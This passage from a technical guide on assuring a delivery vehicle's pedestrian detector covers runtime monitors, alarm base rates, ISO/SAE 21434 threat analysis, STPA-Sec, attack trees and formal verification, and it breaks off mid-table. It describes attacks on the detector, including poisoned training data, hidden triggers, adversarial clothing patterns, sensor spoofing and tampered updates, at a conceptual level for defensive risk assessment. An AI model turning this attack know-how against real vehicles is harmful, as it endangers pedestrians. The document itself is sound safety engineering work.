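Both changes lower accuracy by about three percentage points, but only the first matters for safety. With more low sun, the detector misses five times as many pedestrians, and the vehicle reacts too late about once in 570 hours instead of once in 2,900. An alert for accuracy below 85% would not go off. The team would do better to track the share of driving in low sun, which the vehicle can calculate from its clock, position and heading without labels.

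For shifts that need a faster reaction, Hodge and colleagues recommend setting measurable requirements for the monitor at this stage, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate. Developers could not test the monitor against a requirement as vague as "robust detection".

### Four kinds of runtime monitor

A runtime monitor checks inputs, outputs or the system's state during operation and can trigger a safe response. Runtime monitoring is one of the main measures against uncertainty in the 186 studies that Khan, Beena and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems*. Perception monitors differ mainly in what they check.

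**Input novelty monitors** compare each image with the training images before the detector uses it. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) measure brightness, saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy (how varied the pixel values are). Their monitor flags an image if any of the four values would be extreme for a training image. Glare would probably trigger an alarm, but a pedestrian crouching in ordinary daylight barely changes any of these values. Other monitors compress and rebuild each image, and treat a poor reconstruction as a sign that the image is unfamiliar.

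**Internal activations.** The layers of a neural network calculate intermediate values called activations. Dario and colleagues record the ranges of these values behind correct detections and flag any detection whose values fall outside them. Their monitor checks reported objects, so it is poorly suited to catching a pedestrian the detector misses. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking whether the activations contain the features the model relies on for its answer. An image can look normal and produce a confident answer even when those features are absent.

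**Output uncertainty.** A low detection score, or disagreement between several separately trained models, can indicate a likely error. But detectors can be wrong with high confidence. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) also note in *TRIM* that a missed object may produce no detection, leaving a monitor with no confidence score to check.

A consistency monitor can raise an alarm when a pedestrian disappears between two frames or when camera and radar detections conflict. This would help with the crouching pedestrian in the STPA example, whom the detector had already reported. It does not help with a pedestrian the detector has never reported, unless another sensor detects them. The radar in the previous section also often missed pedestrians in low sun, and in those cases the monitor would find no conflict and raise no alarm.

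A monitor inside the detector needs little extra computing, but Hodge and colleagues warn that its performance is then closely tied to the detector's. A separate monitor is more independent but needs more computing.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose the delivery team builds a monitor that flags 95% of low-sun encounters and 2% of all others. If s is the share of encounters in low sun, the proportion of alarms that are real is:

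P(low sun | alarm) = 0.95 × s / (0.95 × s + 0.02 × (1 − s))

| Share of low sun | Encounters flagged correctly | Encounters flagged wrongly | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.75% | 1.90% | 71% |
| 1% | 0.95% | 1.98% | 32% |

The same monitor can therefore seem reliable in November and unreliable in June, when two out of three alarms are false. An operator who gets used to false alarms in summer may ignore real ones in autumn.

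If the vehicle handles every flagged encounter safely, for example by slowing down in time, only the unflagged 5% of low-sun encounters remain a problem. With low sun in 5% of encounters, the share of missed pedestrians falls from 1.7% to:

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.35 ≈ 0.09%

This is a 20-fold reduction, but 0.09% is still more than 400 times the detector's limit of two in a million encounters. To meet that limit with this detector, the monitor could miss only about one in 8,700 low-sun encounters.

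The calculation also assumes that the monitor's mistakes are independent of the detector's. If thin cloud softens the glare enough that the monitor misses it, but the glare still hides pedestrians from the detector, the unflagged encounters may be among the worst for the detector. If the detector missed the pedestrian in all of them, the result would be 0.25%.

The 2% false-alarm rate applies to whole encounters. If the monitor judged each frame separately and wrongly flagged 2% of them, the vehicle would have 720 false alarms an hour. An assessor should check which unit a published rate refers to.

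The alarms can also reveal slow changes. A monitor does not know when an encounter begins, so it has to run all the time. If pedestrians are equally common in all conditions, the proportion of driving time that it flags is:

a = 0.02 + 0.93 × s

This proportion rises from 2.9% to 6.7% when the share of low sun rises from 1% to 5%, and the team can solve the equation for s. But if a dirty lens raises the rate of false alarms from 2% to 6%, the monitor flags 6.9% of driving time although s is still 1%. The team can tell the two cases apart by comparing the alarms with the sun's calculated position. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* uses several monitors for a similar purpose, and whichever signals first gives a clue to what needs fixing. It separates this slower diagnosis from the safe response, which should start immediately.

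### Familiar errors and harmless surprises

The low-sun monitor works because the team already knows that the detector fails in low sun. A general novelty monitor flags anything unusual, but unusual images are not always the ones the detector gets wrong.

| | Detector is right | Detector is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar image | A pedestrian in a red coat at noon | A grey coat against grey asphalt, as in many training images |
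| Unusual image | A pedestrian in a carnival costume | A pedestrian behind steam from a drain |

A novelty monitor flags unfamiliar inputs, but the team needs alarms for wrong outputs, including those on familiar inputs. Ferreira and colleagues therefore want researchers to judge monitors by how well they detect these errors.

Dario and colleagues tested three monitors for a detector that finds runways in images from a landing aircraft. They used LARD, a public dataset of such images, and ran the tests on 2,212 synthetic images. The first monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were inside the ODD, the second looked for novel inputs, and the third examined internal activations. The last column is calculated from their figures.

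| Monitors | Images with undetected errors | Correctly read images rejected | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| ODD | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Input novelty | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Internal activations | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Together, the three monitors reject 41% of all images, which roughly halves the share of images with an undetected error. Rejecting the same number at random would have reduced that share to 12.0%. Among the images that pass all three monitors, the error rate is still 17.7%. About 20% of random alarms would coincide with a detector error, and the ODD and novelty monitors do little better than that. The activation monitor does clearly better. This comparison undervalues the ODD monitor, however, because an aircraft should not rely on the detector outside the ODD even when the detector happens to be right.

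The researchers then corrupted the images with blur, fog, noise and changes in brightness. With the weakest noise, the detector was right on 68% of the images, but the novelty monitor rejected almost all of them. With the strongest noise, the detector was wrong on 82% of the images. The novelty monitor caught every error, whereas the activation monitor missed errors in 77% of images. Medium frosted-glass blur caused errors in 39% of images, and the novelty monitor caught less than a sixth of these. Testing with only one kind of corruption could therefore greatly overstate or understate how well a monitor works.

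*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) provides a more direct comparison. It tests how well monitors predict when the object detector YOLOv8 will miss a person in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a random image with an error a higher alarm score than a random image without one. Guessing gives 0.5. Three novelty detectors scored between 0.525 and 0.543, so they were almost useless for predicting missed people in ordinary photographs.

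The researchers' own monitor scored 0.929. It compares YOLOv8's internal activations with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model, and treats a mismatch as a sign of failure. With the monitor's threshold set for 5% false alarms, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% without a monitor.

The comparison favours the new monitor because, unlike the novelty detectors, it was trained on examples of the detector's failures. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge this and also tested versions trained on the same examples. One that used a conventional output layer instead of the mismatch reached 83.7%, so most of the gain does not depend on the measure of mismatch. Part of the gain may come from rejecting crowded images, since the test images contain four people on average and the detector is more likely to miss at least one person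 when more are present.

The gain was smaller for unfamiliar images. In rain, snow and fog, the monitor raised the share of people found from 66.1% to 71.4%. On sketches, which are unlike the training data, two of the novelty detectors did better than the new monitor. The delivery team could use a novelty detector for untested conditions and a failure predictor for familiar scenes.

### Results on road data

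In two evaluations on road data, monitors were still far from the 95% and 2% in the low-sun example. TRIM, a monitor by Yatbaz and colleagues, checks a detector that finds road users with lidar. It summarises the detector's activations over four successive frames and estimates whether the detector has just missed something in the area ahead. On nuScenes, a public collection of driving scenes, the detector missed at least one road user in 918 of 6,019 test frames.

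TRIM reached an AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.686 for a version that used only one frame. When set to catch 95% of the frames with a miss, it also flagged 75.9% of the frames without one. At that setting, 18% of its alarms would be correct, barely more than the 15% of frames that contain a miss. Monitors based on the detector's confidence did worse than random guessing. Yatbaz and colleagues think this is because frames with a miss tend to contain more objects, so at least one of them usually gets a high score.

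The researchers describe TRIM as a lightweight additional signal and do not recommend relying on it alone. A related version predicted misses half a second ahead about as well as it detected current ones. That would give the delivery vehicle another 5 m to react, but the researchers caution that some of the predicted misses may be old errors that continued.

TRIM has a harder task than the low-sun monitor. Low sun is a single condition that the vehicle can largely calculate, while a road user can be missed for many reasons, and TRIM has to infer the miss from the same detector that made it. The team should not expect a general error monitor to reach the rates of one built for a known condition.

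In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) looked for such conditions automatically by learning readable rules that link weather, time of day, type of road and image quality to a detector's errors. On BDD100K, the road images that Herd and colleagues also used, their method found ten groups of conditions and classified the detector as unreliable in two. One consisted of dark, low-contrast images from city streets on clear nights, and the other of certain images from city streets on overcast days. The researchers excluded both from the ODD.

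They then tested several monitors on images inside the new ODD. A monitor that raised alarms at random caught errors in 20.2% of images, more than any other. A decision tree caught errors in 19.3%. The monitor with readable rules caught errors in only 1.8% of images and missed them in 39.7%, but it rejected few images the detector had read correctly. It caught none of the misses that could have led to a collision with a stopped car. Salvi and colleagues argue that the restricted ODD left little for it to catch. That is plausible for these dangerous misses, which were rare, but not for errors in general, because the detector still missed objects in about two in five images.

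The figures also need checking. Under the paper's definitions, the errors a monitor catches and the errors it misses must add up to the detector's total error rate, which is the same for every monitor. The sums range from 39.6% to 47.5%, so the monitors may not have been tested on the same images. The paper's search for unreliable conditions is more useful to the delivery team, which could run it on its own recordings to look for other conditions like low sun.

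Before relying on a monitor, the team should replay recorded approaches and count the late reactions it does not prevent and the needless interventions it causes. The team should then compare both counts with those for a monitor that raises the same number of alarms at random.

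## Adding security threats to the safety analysis

In low sun, the delivery vehicle's detector misses the pedestrian for ten consecutive frames in 35% of encounters. Only 1% of encounters happen in low sun, so the overall probability of ten consecutive misses is just 0.35%. An attacker who wants the vehicle to hit a pedestrian can wait for low sun and raise that probability a hundredfold without touching the vehicle.

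An attacker can also defeat several safeguards at once. Suppose the camera and the radar receive their software from the same update server. An attacker who controls it can disable both with one update, so multiplying their failure probabilities is no longer valid. If all 100 vehicles are on the road and each meets a pedestrian standing in its path once in ten hours, the fleet has ten such encounters an hour. If half of them end in a collision, as assumed earlier, the vehicles would hit five people in the first hour.

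Wright, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Traditional Hazards Analysis Methods to Address Cyber Risks*, point out that analysts often discard scenarios that need several independent events, because the combined probability is very low. An attacker can deliberately cause those events in sequence. Wright and colleagues recommend judging attacks by plausibility or feasibility, and giving "no or low credit" to any safeguard an attacker could reach through a digital path. The delivery vehicle's radar, blank-image check and low-sun monitor would all lose their credit because an update can change them, while a motor too weak to drive the vehicle faster than 10 m/s would keep its credit.

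### Where attacks on a learned component enter

| Threat | Where it enters | Effect | Why ordinary checks may miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Fleet server, labelling contractor | The detector learns to ignore some pedestrians | The test images may come from the same source |
| Hidden trigger | Training data, a purchased model | The detector fails only when a certain pattern is in view | The test images do not contain the pattern |
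| Altered input | The street, for example printed clothing | The detector misses or invents a pedestrian | Every part works as designed |
| False sensor signal | Radar, satellite receiver | Objects appear or vanish, or the position is wrong | The signal has the right format |
| Tampered update | Release server, service port | The vehicle runs a different model or threshold | The vehicle may accept the update as genuine |

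The HILLS guide word "perturbed" covers tampering with data, but the team still has to look for threats to the sensors and updates.

Hidden triggers are especially hard to find by testing. Even the 1.5 million failure-free encounters needed to support the detector's target provide no evidence about a trigger that appears in none of them.

Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, poisoned half of the training images for a road-sign classifier. Its accuracy was 94% with the original dataset and 6% with the poisoned one. The delivery team would notice this drop in any release test that covered the affected images. An attack that leaves accuracy on ordinary images unchanged should worry the team more.

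An attacker can feed false signals to a sensor without access to the software. *SoK* (Bulusu, 2025) describes attacks that make lidar report ghost obstacles or miss real ones, and false satellite signals that mislead navigation. If the delivery vehicle sets its clock by satellite, a false signal could also give it the wrong time. It might then calculate that the sun is still high and not slow down for the glare.

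### One threat through ISO/SAE 21434

ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity standard, includes a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). The team first identifies assets, which are things worth protecting, and the damage scenarios that could follow if someone compromised them. It then describes how someone could compromise each asset (the threat scenario) and lists the steps an attacker would take (the attack path). Finally, the team rates the impact of the damage and the feasibility of the attack, combines the ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5, and decides what to do about the risk.

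| Activity | Entry for the delivery vehicle |
|---|---|
| Asset | The detector's model file, whose integrity matters |
| Damage scenario | A vehicle does not brake for a pedestrian |
| Impact | Severe, the highest of four levels |
| Threat scenario | Someone replaces the model with an altered one |
| Attack path A | Read the secret update key, which all vehicles share, from a spare control unit, then send out an altered model |
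| Attack path B | Enter the release server through a stolen account |

ISO/SAE 21434 does not prescribe a method for rating feasibility, but its annex gives three examples. The most detailed one adds up scores for the effort an attack requires. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, list the example thresholds. A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. With invented ratings, the two paths score:

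| Path | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window of opportunity | Equipment | Total | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | High |
| B | 4 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 21 | Low |

The team rates the threat scenario by its most feasible attack path, so its feasibility is "high". *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) describes an example matrix in which high feasibility and the most serious impact give a risk of 5.

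The company can avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk. Here it should reduce the risk by permanently closing the service port and giving the vehicles a key that can verify updates but not create them. This leaves path B and lowers the risk to 3.

The result is sensitive to the time estimate. Path A has a time score of 4 because the team expects the attack to take up to a month. The next step on the scale, up to six months, scores 17. If the team had chosen that step, the total would have been 23 and the risk would have been 3 even with the port still open.

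Breier and Hou found the same instability in hardware attacks. One attack uses an electromagnetic pulse to disturb the check of an update. Its feasibility ranged from very low to high, depending on the attacker's access to the vehicle and whether they could copy a published method or had to work one out. Under the standard's other two example approaches, every attack that needs physical access has very low feasibility. Path A would then have a risk of only 2, and moving the key to a well-protected chip would not change that risk.

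They propose rating an attack by how hard it is for someone who copies a known method, and assuming a component has no resistance to attack until there is evidence that it does. They examined ten published attacks on automotive components. Seven involved a debug, programming, boot, diagnostic or update mechanism, and four involved an attack on a cryptographic computation. Ten selected studies cannot show how common each type is, but the delivery company should check its service port before it pays a laboratory to attack its encryption.

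### Rating attacks on models

The scores suit a stolen key better than a pattern on a jacket. Suppose a specialist spends a month developing a printed pattern that hides its wearer from the detector, using confidential knowledge of the model and special equipment. Somebody else then buys the finished jacket. With invented ratings in the same order as above, their totals are:

specialist: 4 + 6 + 7 + 4 + 4 = 25, very low feasibility

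buyer: 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, high feasibility

According to Breier and Hou, smart card evaluators rate the effort of discovering an attack separately from the effort of repeating it, a distinction that ISO/SAE 21434 does not make. For attacks on models, the team should rate both and base its decision on whichever takes less effort.

The knowledge score can also be misleading. *FRAME* (2025), a risk assessment framework for attacks on machine learning, separates attackers who know the model's internals from those who see only its output scores and those who see only its decisions. Even if the delivery company keeps its model secret, anyone on the pavement can see whether the vehicle brakes, which can reveal the model's decisions.

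Some researchers keep the standard's factors but redefine their levels. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), which assesses attacks on AI assistants, defines the levels of expertise by reference to data scientists, and the levels of window of opportunity by how often someone could carry out the attack. Clearer levels may help two analysts reach the same rating, but the ratings still depend on judgement.

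Schröder and Breier doubt that one number can represent an attacker's effort, because seconds, computer memory and the number of steps have no common unit. They report each measure separately, along with the damage. Their attack took 21 steps and 1,037 seconds on a desktop computer. The reported damage value of 4.62 must be wrong, since it is supposed to be the sum of four numbers that are each at most 1. The values in their table give 3.89.

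On the standard's scale, 1,037 seconds would score 0 for time. That score leaves out the main obstacle, which is getting permission to change half of the training data. For poisoning, the delivery team should therefore concentrate on who can add images or labels, and how many they could change before somebody noticed.

Newer guidance, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, was about to be published when Breier and Hou wrote. It introduces targeted attack feasibility, the feasibility an attack should have after countermeasures, but does not provide a ready-made feasibility scale for models. The team could set this target to "low" for printed patterns, but would then need evidence from tests with altered images, and perhaps from formal robustness proofs, before giving the detector any credit for resisting them.

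### STPA-Sec

TARA starts with assets, but a team that has already done an STPA can start with the unsafe control actions it identified. STPA-Sec, which Kou and colleagues credit to William Young and Nancy Leveson, extends STPA to security. The team keeps the same losses, hazards and control structure and considers how someone could deliberately cause each unsafe control action.

| Unsafe control action | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause |
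|---|---|---|
| The brake controller brakes too late for a pedestrian | Low sun | An altered model ignores people who wear a certain pattern |
| The brake controller brakes fully on a clear road with a car close behind | A shadow | Someone holds up a picture of a pedestrian |
| The operator restarts the vehicle with a person in front of it | Glare on the video | The operator receives an old video of an empty street |
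| The training team releases a model that misses pedestrians | Missing low-sun images | Poisoned labels |

The team can often use one constraint against both causes. The proposed 1 m/s limit after a restart, for example, protects the person in front of the vehicle whether glare or a false video misled the operator.

The control structure is also a weakness of the method, because an attacker is not limited to the connections it shows. The delivery vehicle's diagram has no service port, so an analyst working from it is unlikely to find path A. *Joint safety and security risk analysis in industrial cyber-physical systems* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar criticism from 2016, that the control loop lacks security-related elements and so gives a limited view of what an attacker sees. A later variant, STPA-SafeSec, adds a diagram of the real components and maps the abstract control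 structure onto it.

Wright and colleagues compared six hazard analysis methods with the 12 principles of their own approach to cyber risks. STPA matched the most principles, seven, while HAZOP and FMEA each matched five. None of the six methods covered the supply chain, so a company that buys a trained detector has to analyze supply chain risks separately.

### From 4 hazards to 246 attack paths

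Dantas, Barner and colleagues (2022, *Technical Report*) applied a safety analysis and then a threat analysis to a model of Apollo, an open-source driving system. They identified 4 hazards and 21 loss scenarios using STPA and the risk assessment of ISO 26262. For the threat analysis, they turned the hazards into damage scenarios and treated the functions, messages and hardware in the loss scenarios as assets. If a loss scenario involved an "erroneous" message, they inferred that the message's integrity needed protection, and if it involved a lost message, they inferred that its availability did.

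A program then searched the architecture for ways to reach these assets and found 246 attack paths. Of these, 152 began at an external interface, such as a camera or Bluetooth, and 94 involved an attacker already inside the vehicle's software.

One path exposed a questionable design decision in Apollo, which can receive the state of a traffic light by radio as well as by camera and gives priority to the radio message. A false message could therefore send the car through a red light. The researchers found the corresponding lines in Apollo's code but did not carry out the attack on a vehicle.

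Many of the paths share their first steps, so the number of paths does not measure how insecure Apollo is. Filters at two points would cover 62 of the 152 external paths, and digital signatures would in principle deal with all 94 internal ones. The program determines only whether an attacker can reach a component. It can find a route from the camera to the list of obstacles, but it cannot determine whether a printed pattern would fool the perception model.

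### Attack trees under a fault tree

An attack tree has the attacker's goal at the top and the steps needed to reach it below, joined by AND and OR gates. An analyst can attach an attack tree to a fault tree at any event that an attack could cause.

Pekaric, Groner and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems*, give the example of a drone that crashes into a person. In the fault tree, the crash can happen because a rotor breaks or because the drone is out of control, for instance after losing messages. Someone can also cause message loss by flooding the network with traffic, so the researchers attach an attack tree for flooding at that point.

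The combined tree is useful for finding safeguards that share a weakness. In the delivery vehicle's fault tree, an AND gate joins "camera misses pedestrian" and "radar misses pedestrian". A tampered update can cause both. If an analyst assigns it a probability of 0.001 and treats the two copies as independent events, the gate gives one in a million:

0.001 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁶

But it is the same update, so the correct result is 0.001. That figure may be a guess, but the team has learned that one act can defeat both sensors.

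Pekaric and colleagues take their attack probabilities from a public system that predicts how likely attackers are to exploit a known software vulnerability. This keeps the process largely automatic, but they do not consider who the attacker is. A hidden trigger in the company's own detector would not appear in a list of published vulnerabilities, so the analyst would have to add it by hand.

*Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security* (2025) instead uses copulas, functions that describe how two uncertain quantities depend on each other. It tests five forms of dependence in simulation. To use such a model, the delivery team would need data on how often attacks and failures coincide, which it is unlikely to have.

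### Together, in sequence or separately

Sun and colleagues describe 19 methods for analysing safety and security jointly. Most are integrated methods, which combine existing techniques such as attack trees and fault trees. A few are unified methods, which use the same process for both, for example by treating every risk as an uncontrolled flow of energy or information. They mention one comparison in which one such method was about as complete as STPA-based methods and took similar effort. They assess the methods on 12 criteria, such as whether a method is graphical, but don't measure how many risks each one finds.

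For the delivery company, the practical choice is how to organise the work:

| Arrangement | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Together | The team sees shared causes and conflicts early | The specialists have to agree on terms and on one model |
| Safety first, then security | Every hazard gets a security check | The team can miss harms that are not on the hazard list |
| Separately, then reconciled | Each group uses methods it knows | Conflicts appear late, or not at all if nobody compares the measures |

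Dantas and colleagues illustrate the weakness of starting with safety. A wrong route might get a low safety rating because it is easy to control, but an attacker could use it to abduct the passengers. Similarly, an attacker could lure the delivery vehicle into a yard to steal the parcels.

There are good reasons to keep some safety and security work separate. Pekaric and colleagues note that experts find it much easier to build their own fault trees or attack trees than a combined one, so the group's software combines the trees for them. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper on terminology, observes that the safety and security communities differ in processes, language and professional philosophy, and argues that joint analysis depends on keeping the two concepts distinct.

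The delivery company could start with its STPA, because the hazards and control structure already exist. Security specialists would then add the service port, the suppliers and the harms missing from the hazard list, and rate the attack paths. Finally, the safety and security teams should together review every proposed measure that can stop the vehicle, delay a command or open an access route, since these are the most likely to conflict.

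### A safe stop that anyone can provoke

Sun and colleagues give two examples of conflict between safety and security. A car that unlocks its doors after rolling over helps rescuers but also thieves. Authentication keeps intruders away from a safety function but delays its use. If the delivery vehicle spends 0.3 s checking that a stop command comes from the operator, it travels another 3 m.

Braking creates the delivery vehicle's most difficult conflict between safety and security. The vehicle brakes if either the camera or the radar reports a pedestrian, so anyone with a convincing picture of a person can stop it. A forced stop can block an ambulance or cause a rear-end collision. If the operator needs a minute to check each stop, a group that provokes one stop a minute will keep the operator fully occupied.

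A security engineer might therefore suggest that the vehicle brake only when both sensors agree. In the earlier example, the camera misses the pedestrian for ten frames in 0.35% of encounters, the radar misses them in about 2%, and both do so in 0.17%. The share of encounters in which at least one sensor misses the pedestrian is:

0.35% + 2% − 0.17% ≈ 2.2%

The new rule would make the vehicle miss pedestrians about 13 times as often, even without an attack. A better design lets either sensor trigger braking and limits what an attacker gains by forcing a stop. The vehicle could move to the kerb once its path is clear, keep its parcel compartment locked and report places where it stops unusually often.

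Apollo's traffic-light problem involves a similar trade-off. Dantas and colleagues suggest comparing the radio message with the camera and putting the car into a safe state if they disagree. With this check, an attacker could no longer use a false message alone to send the car through a red light, but could use one to make it stop at a green light.

A safe stop can also give an attacker new access. In *Safety Graph*, Podder, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied this in a simulated chemical plant whose control network ran on virtual machines. They combined an attack graph, which shows how an intruder moves through a network, with a fault tree and an event tree, which follows the responses to a fault. Planning software then searched for routes to a critical failure. It found none using only the attack graph and the fault tree. With the event tree included, it found a route in which an attack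 caused a fault, the response to the fault made a second attack possible, and the second attack led to the critical failure. The researchers reproduced every step on their test bench.

The method covers only known vulnerabilities and documented procedures, but the delivery team can apply the idea without the software. Suppose the vehicle opens a remote diagnostic connection after every unexplained stop so that engineers can check the camera. Anyone who can cause such a stop can open that connection whenever they like. The connection should be read-only, and the vehicle should require the same authentication as at any other time.

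## Proving limits on behaviour and enforcing them at runtime

A formal proof covers every case within stated limits, not just those someone tested, which makes it attractive against an attacker searching for a case the testers missed. Researchers can prove that a network's answer stays the same when its input changes by a bounded amount. They can also prove that a closed loop, in which a network's commands move the vehicle and the movement changes the network's next input, never reaches an unsafe state.

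### Small changes to an image

Robustness verification starts with one image x₀ and a limit ε on how far each colour value may move. The tool has to show that:

answer(x) = answer(x₀) for every image x in which |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for each value i

No tool can try all of these images, so tools calculate bounds instead. Suppose a tiny network receives one brightness value x between 0.4 and 0.6. One neuron outputs x, another outputs 1 − x, and the network reports a pedestrian if their sum is above 0.85. Each output lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so the sum must lie between 0.8 and 1.2. This bound is too loose to prove that the network always reports a pedestrian. The sum is actually always 1, but the calculation doesn't account for one output falling as the other rises. If the tool splits the range at x = 0.5, one output is at least 0.4 and the other at least 0.5 in each half. The sum is therefore at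 least 0.9, which is above the threshold and completes the proof.

Splitting quickly increases the computation needed, since halving the ranges of 20 inputs gives about a million cases. The best tools therefore track linear relations between neurons, which gives tighter bounds, and split only where the bounds are still too loose.

A robustness proof shows that the detector responds consistently to images similar to x₀, but that response may be wrong. If the detector misses the pedestrian in x₀, the proof shows only that it also misses her in all the similar images.

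### How large the network can be

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) compared 13 tools on the same queries. For each query, a tool can find a proof, find a counterexample or run out of time. The table shows some results for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Proved | Refuted | No answer |
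|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image generator with distance estimator | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Classifier for small photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |

The number of inputs that vary seems to matter at least as much as the number of parameters. The largest network in the competition, the image classifier VGG16, has 138 million parameters, but some of its 18 queries vary only one pixel. An assessor told that a tool can handle a network of a certain size should therefore ask how many inputs were allowed to vary.

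α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, or 94%. Nearly a third of those queries concern small text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, so this rate does not carry over to camera networks. The benchmark closest to the delivery vehicle's detector is a shrunken version of the object detector YOLOv2, which takes images 52 pixels high. In the delivery vehicle's images, a pedestrian at 25 m is already 64 pixels tall.

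Making robustness easier to prove also reduces accuracy. In one benchmark of classifiers trained for such proofs, a network with ε = 2/255, which lets each colour value move by two of its 255 steps, classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and the tool could prove 66.0% both correct and robust. For a similar network with ε = 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Even that limit allows a change of only about 3% of the brightness range, and low sun can change an image far more.

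The tools contain bugs. The organisers judged 94 results from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner to be incorrect or to lack a valid counterexample. They found no such results from the runner-up, Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding assistant. But the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. The delivery team should check any proof it relies on with at least two independent tools.

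### A braking loop, step by step

Reachability analysis calculates every state that a closed loop can reach from a given range of starting states. Suppose the delivery company replaces its fixed braking command with a small network that chooses how hard to brake. The analysis goes as follows:

1. The analyst chooses the starting range. Here the pedestrian is 18 to 19 m away and the vehicle drives at 9.5 to 10 m/s.
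2. A verification tool bounds the network's commands for every distance and speed in the range. Suppose it proves that the network always asks for between 4.5 and 5 m/s².
3. The analyst calculates all the distances and speeds that are possible half a second later.
4. If the new range contains no collision, it becomes the starting range for the next half-second.

While the vehicle is braking, the third step uses the equations of motion for a braking rate a and a time step t:

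new speed = v − a × t

new distance = d − v × t + a × t² / 2

The smallest new distance comes from the smallest old distance, the highest speed and the weakest braking. The brakes do not act during the first half-second. The table rounds lower limits down and upper limits up so that rounding cannot hide a collision.

| Time | Distance to the pedestrian | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 18.0–19.0 m | 9.5–10.0 m/s |
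| 0.5 s | 13.0–14.3 m | 9.5–10.0 m/s |
| 1.0 s | 8.5–10.2 m | 7.0–7.8 m/s |
| 1.5 s | 5.2–7.3 m | 4.5–5.5 m/s |
| 2.0 s | 3.0–5.7 m | 2.0–3.3 m/s |
| 2.5 s | 2.0–5.3 m | 0–1.0 m/s |
| 3.0 s | 1.8–5.3 m | 0 m/s |

From every state in the first row, the vehicle stops at least 1.8 m short of the pedestrian.

Now suppose the tool can prove only that the network commands at least 2 m/s² in the first half-second of braking. After 1 s, the vehicle could be 8.25 m away and still moving at 9 m/s. It would then need 9 m to stop at 4.5 m/s², so the analysis cannot rule out a collision. The network may brake too gently, or the bound may be too loose. The analyst can split the starting range and repeat the calculation, or search for a real collision in simulation.

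The ranges also contain impossible combinations. At 1.0 s, the table allows a vehicle to be 8.6 m away and driving at only 7 m/s, but only vehicles that started fast and braked weakly get that close, so they would still be moving faster than that. These combinations do no harm here, but in a control loop that includes steering they can make the analysis report collisions that cannot happen. Some tools therefore use shapes that preserve the relation between distance and speed, such as star sets. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study that used star sets to verify controllers trained by trial and error, including one for emergency braking.

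The calculation covers only the time it simulates. A safety certificate can cover unlimited time by defining a set of safe states and proving that the system never leaves it. The certificates in the competition involve at most six state variables, and *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists scalability among the field's current challenges.

### What the proof assumes about the camera

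The braking proof uses the true distance to the pedestrian, but the vehicle has only the distance its detector reports. For the proof to apply to the vehicle, the team would have to prove that the detector is correct on every image of a pedestrian, and no formula defines which images those are.

One way around this is to model the street with a second network. In the competition's distance benchmark, this network, the generator, takes a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings, and produces a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. The first network then estimates the distance from the image, and the tools have to prove that the estimate stays close to the original distance. The inputs to check are then five numbers instead of an image, but the proof covers only images the generator can produce, which excludes glare if its training data contained none.

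The more common solution is to assume a limit on the perception error. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) calls this limit a perception contract and describes it as a simplified model whose possible outputs include all those of the real perception system. If the control loop is safe with the simplified model, it is also safe with the real system, provided the real system's outputs stay within the contract.

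For the delivery vehicle, the contract could apply on dry streets at up to 10 m/s, when a pedestrian is standing in the path between 15 m and 25 m away. It contains three limits:

- The detector misses the pedestrian in at most n consecutive frames.
- It reports the pedestrian at most E metres too far away.
- Each report arrives at most δ seconds after the camera takes the image.

The controller brakes when the reported distance is 25 m or less. If the detector reports the pedestrian E metres too far away, this happens at a true distance of 25 − E. In the worst case, a frame has just passed, so the vehicle travels another metre before the next one. Each missed frame costs a further metre, and the delay costs 10 × δ. The vehicle must still receive the report by the time the pedestrian is 15 m away:

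25 − E − 1 − n − 10 × δ ≥ 15, so E ≤ 9 − n − 10 × δ

| Missed frames in a row | Delay | Largest permitted overestimate |
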